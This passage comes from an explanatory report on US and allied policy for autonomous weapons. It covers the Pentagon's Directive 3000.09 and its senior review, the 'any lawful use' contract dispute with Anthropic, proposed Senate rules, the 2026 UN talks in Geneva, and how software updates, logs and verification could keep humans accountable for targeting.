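The exemption from senior review for weapons that defend bases and crewed craft makes sense for a ship with 55 seconds to stop a missile. But it also covers the kind of weapon that has killed friendly aircrew. The Patriot battery that shot down an American pilot in 2003 was operating in automatic mode to defend against missiles, and a new weapon for that job could be exempt from the review today.

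Whether the pirate-hunting craft needs the review depends on its planned use. It needs the review if it chooses which boats to hunt, but not if an officer marks each one. If it fires only at boats that attack it, while an officer watches, its makers might claim the exemption for defending unmanned craft, even though the boats have people in them.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed craft, or software that isn't part of a weapon.

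### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it never used. The 2023 version doesn't use it either. The senior review exists so that officials can approve some weapons that select their own targets. A human-in-the-loop rule would leave them nothing to approve and would also rule out automatic missile defence.

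American diplomats have defended the vagueness. In 2016 they told the United Nations that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security. That is reasonable, since a gun firing at missiles over open water needs less supervision than a drone over a town, but a standard that changes with every case is hard to break.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong about the text, which does not require a human in the loop. It may describe what the military does, because Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could change that practice without violating the directive.

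Some Pentagon leaders have made the opposite mistake, treating the senior review as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all, according to Lawfare. Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### "Any lawful use"

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He issued the strategy for an "AI-first" force the same month.

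Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed two of its limits. One barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and the other barred domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". The Cove gives the dates:

- 27 February: a presidential order ended Anthropic's federal contract.
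- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in northern California, issued a preliminary injunction.
- 8 April: an appeals court in Washington, D.C., denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay.

Anthropic won temporary relief in one court but failed to get it in another. Neither ruling settled whether a vendor may impose such limits.

The Pentagon holds that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", an official told NOTUS. When a vendor limits how the military can use its software, people who are neither elected nor under military command make part of a military decision. The effect can be serious, as Ukraine found in 2022 when Elon Musk refused to switch on Starlink for its sea drones. A commander whose system combines software from five companies might also have to learn five sets of restrictions.

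The best argument against a contract that allows "any lawful use" is that the law excludes little. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them. The directive also includes the principle that military AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for those uses, and "any lawful use" is far from well defined. A company that knows its model makes too many mistakes to choose targets has good reason to say so before the sale.

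A limit agreed in advance is much easier to defend than a vendor's power to shut a system off during an operation. The Pentagon can buy another model or do without if Anthropic refuses to sell its own for some purpose. But if a vendor shuts off a system while a craft is chasing pirates, the crew of the merchant ship may die.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than they may seem from the dispute. War with Iran began the day after the order ending the company's contract, and NOTUS says Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. The limit on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented this use, because it didn't cover software that suggests targets for people to approve.

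### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Its stated aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

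The case for moving faster is serious. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and that the people writing it have to consider what adversaries are introducing. Slow approval can also lead to deaths if it keeps a working missile defence off a ship. Annual reviews seem sensible whatever one thinks of the deadline, since the Pentagon took more than ten years to revise the 2012 directive.

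Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the countries where these happened might then restrict American bases and flights (Gallego, 2026). An adversary who understood this could deliberately cause such an incident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too soon. The enemy in the Naval Postgraduate School's hospital-ship mission follows the same logic, but wants the fleet to ground its unmanned systems.

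Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that threat and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His letter, dated 12 June, asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he sent it, he told NOTUS that he hadn't heard back, and warned that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to go to war.

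The 90 days ended on 3 September. There appears to be no public report of a revised directive, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can read, and they can't tell whether the senior review will survive.

The Yeshiva World reported a tightening of targeting procedures at Central Command. The tightening affects how one command's staff verify targets, but not the directive, which the command has no power to amend.

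### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. Liang writes that they would put the senior review into law and require autonomous weapons to have:

- a way for human operators to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
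- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it isn't hostile to these weapons.

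Putting the review into law would be the most important change, because the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. The list of features would matter less, because a weapon could have every one of them and still give its supervisor only two seconds to look at a target. Witnesses at the September hearing made much the same complaint about approval buttons. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgement would look like.

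Enforcement would also need money. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, Liang reports.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thinks Congress could usefully put the human role into law. Both views can be right, because soldiers have every reason to reject a weapon that might kill them but less reason if its mistakes would harm strangers instead.

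The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate rules.

### A command for unmanned weapons

At the same time, Hegseth was reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by early July he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) says he proposed Autonomous Warfare Command in September because the Pentagon's buying system wasn't keeping up with the technology.

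The Pentagon plans to give the president a name for the first commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation. The Senate committee had recommended its own robotics command, so it and the Pentagon disagree more about who decides the command's powers than about whether to have one.

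The mission in the memo is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and keep them adapting. The mission doesn't mention testing or human judgement. This omission may not matter, because the directive would bind the new command too. But the command's leaders will want to show that they have fielded weapons fast, so someone outside the command should decide whether those weapons are ready.

### The wording that allies use

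The Cove compares the standards of countries that might fight together:

| Who | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight"; elsewhere, "meaningful human control" | Defence rules of 2024; wider defence AI policy |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | AI principles of 2021, revised 2024 |
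| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Defence AI policy, March 2026 |

The Cove calls the American, British and NATO standards siblings because all three rest on the same law of armed conflict. The choice between "judgement", "oversight" and "control" could still matter. An officer can exercise judgement before launch and then lose contact with the craft, whereas oversight suggests that someone is watching and control suggests that someone can change what happens. Under emission control, the pirate-hunting craft could meet the American standard for hours while nobody oversaw or controlled it in the ordinary sense.

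Australia has not yet turned its principles into a standard for officers approving strikes. It also did not join a September 2025 statement in which 42 states called for meaningful human control.

### Russia and China

Russia contends that the existing law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the UN talks, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia's position on the need for a treaty is therefore close to that of the United States.

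China has sounded more favourable to a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. Its 2018 position paper for the same talks listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it attacks regardless of conditions or targets. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon. In a 2022 paper, China classed weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. By that test, a drone that chooses its own targets would be acceptable as long as people could reliably switch it off.

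### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. All 128 member states have to agree before anything passes.

The September session was already difficult. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said Washington's position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States preferred guidelines to a treaty because it says existing law is sufficient, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. Diplomats also said Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win their backing.

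In October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, called for treaty negotiations with a strict timetable. They proposed three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days. Britain didn't join them, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports.

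Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Jurist cites the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, though being open to a treaty commits a government to very little.

The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording that he describes are specific:

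| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate", as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 am | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no prohibitions or restrictions |

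Russia's chief delegate reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorized him to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks ended just before 5 am on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

Under the final text, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, as Jurist reports. A mandate to draft an instrument does go further than another round of discussion, but any one of the 128 states can still block a treaty in 2028.

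The American and Russian argument about existing law is partly right, because attacking civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine selects them. But existing law doesn't specify how long a person must look at a target, or whether anyone must look at all. Governments that want a treaty think the law needs such rules because it was written without automated targeting in mind.

Supporters could now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin by binding many states that don't make the most advanced weapons.

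### When the software changes

A navy can change the software on the pirate-hunting craft within two months of certifying it. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that went through the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. After smaller changes, testers only have to confirm that critical safety features still work and examine any new behaviour. The armed service that owns the weapon submits it for review, so in practice that service first judges whether a change is big enough to require one.

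Testing may also be too slow. Suppose a company updates the craft's recognition software every four weeks and a proper test takes six. If the navy tests one version at a time, it can test only two of every three updates, and the craft's software is always at least six weeks old. If the navy skips the test, it sends out a craft with untested software. The directive calls for both rapid reprogramming and rigorous testing, which will often conflict in wartime.

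A software update can also make a good supervisor worse. Suppose the old version often mistook fishing boats for pirates at dusk, and supervisors learned to check carefully anything it flagged then. The new version does well at dusk but makes mistakes in rain. It may make fewer errors overall, yet its supervisors will be suspicious at the wrong times. A navy should retest the craft and its supervisors together after any update that changes which mistakes the software makes. If the navy adopts the Naval Postgraduate School's qualification levels, each certificate should name the software version.

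Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive. The Cove suggests that Australia require a new legal review whenever such software changes after entering service. It uses the Anthropic dispute to show that a force may suddenly have to change its model for reasons unrelated to the battlefield.

### What to record

The directive calls for technology that staff can audit and for data collection after fielding, but it doesn't list which records to keep from each attack. The records proposed by the Senate committee would add the data and logic used to select targets. The Cove proposes that units also record the model's name, its confidence score, the evidence staff used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data.

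Those records describe the machine better than the supervisor. To judge the supervision of the pirate mission, an investigator would also need:

- the photograph the officer saw, and how long the officer had to look at it
- what the officer decided
- whether the link was working
- the signed orders and software version in use

The log has to include rejected recommendations. If the craft recommends attacking 200 boats and the officer rejects 30, a log of attacks alone would omit the 30 cases that show whether the officer was catching mistakes. Many of those cases would count as near misses and belong in the Senate's proposed repository.

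A craft under emission control can't transmit its log, and if it sinks, the log may sink with it. A navy could fit a recorder that floats free, like the emergency beacons ships carry. The recorder would need strong encryption in case the enemy found it first.

### When a partner's machine errs

In The Cove's 90-second scenario, an ally supplied the software, and the ally's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target. The Australian commander hasn't met any of them. He asks his legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's.

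The commander answers to Australian law, but The Cove argues that in practice Australian officers work to whatever standard the ally built into the tool. They are responsible for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

Responsibility is clearest when a partner's own troops operate the weapon. The United States was responsible for the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, even though Britain held its own inquiry. If an Australian officer approves an ally's recommendation, Australia is responsible for the approval, although the ally may share the blame if its data was bad.

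The hardest case is when an Australian launches an ally's weapon that then picks its own target. Command responsibility covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but software can't commit a crime. Just Security finds a similar gap in the case of the scattered tank formation. If the swarm breaks the law while hunting for the tanks, it isn't clear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. As with the fishing boat that the pirate-hunting craft sank, responsibility may depend on whether launching the weapon was an unreasonable risk.

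Before they deploy, allies could agree whose rules of engagement a weapon's software follows, who may change its settings, and who gets the logs after a mistake. Without the logs, an inquiry in Australia might establish that an Australian officer trusted an ally's software, but not why the software was wrong.

### What outsiders can check

Rules about what a force may attack are much easier to check from outside than rules about how it decides:

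| Rule | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Very little, since the Pentagon rarely discusses individual weapons |
| "Appropriate" human judgement | Nothing definite, because nobody has defined it |
| Human approval of every strike | Almost nothing without the logs |
| Incident reports (proposed) | Congress could read them, if the services filed them honestly |
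| No attacks on schools or hospitals | Quite a lot, from satellite images, wreckage and witnesses |

Amnesty International could date the wall at the Minab school from satellite images, but such images can't show who looked at the target file. A treaty that required human control would be hard to verify for the same reason. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

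Armed forces could let investigators check their logs later without publishing secrets. Each day a navy could release a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry but reveals nothing about the contents. If a craft sank a fishing boat, investigators with access to the logs could use that day's code to confirm that nobody had edited them since. They would still have to trust that the navy had logged everything.
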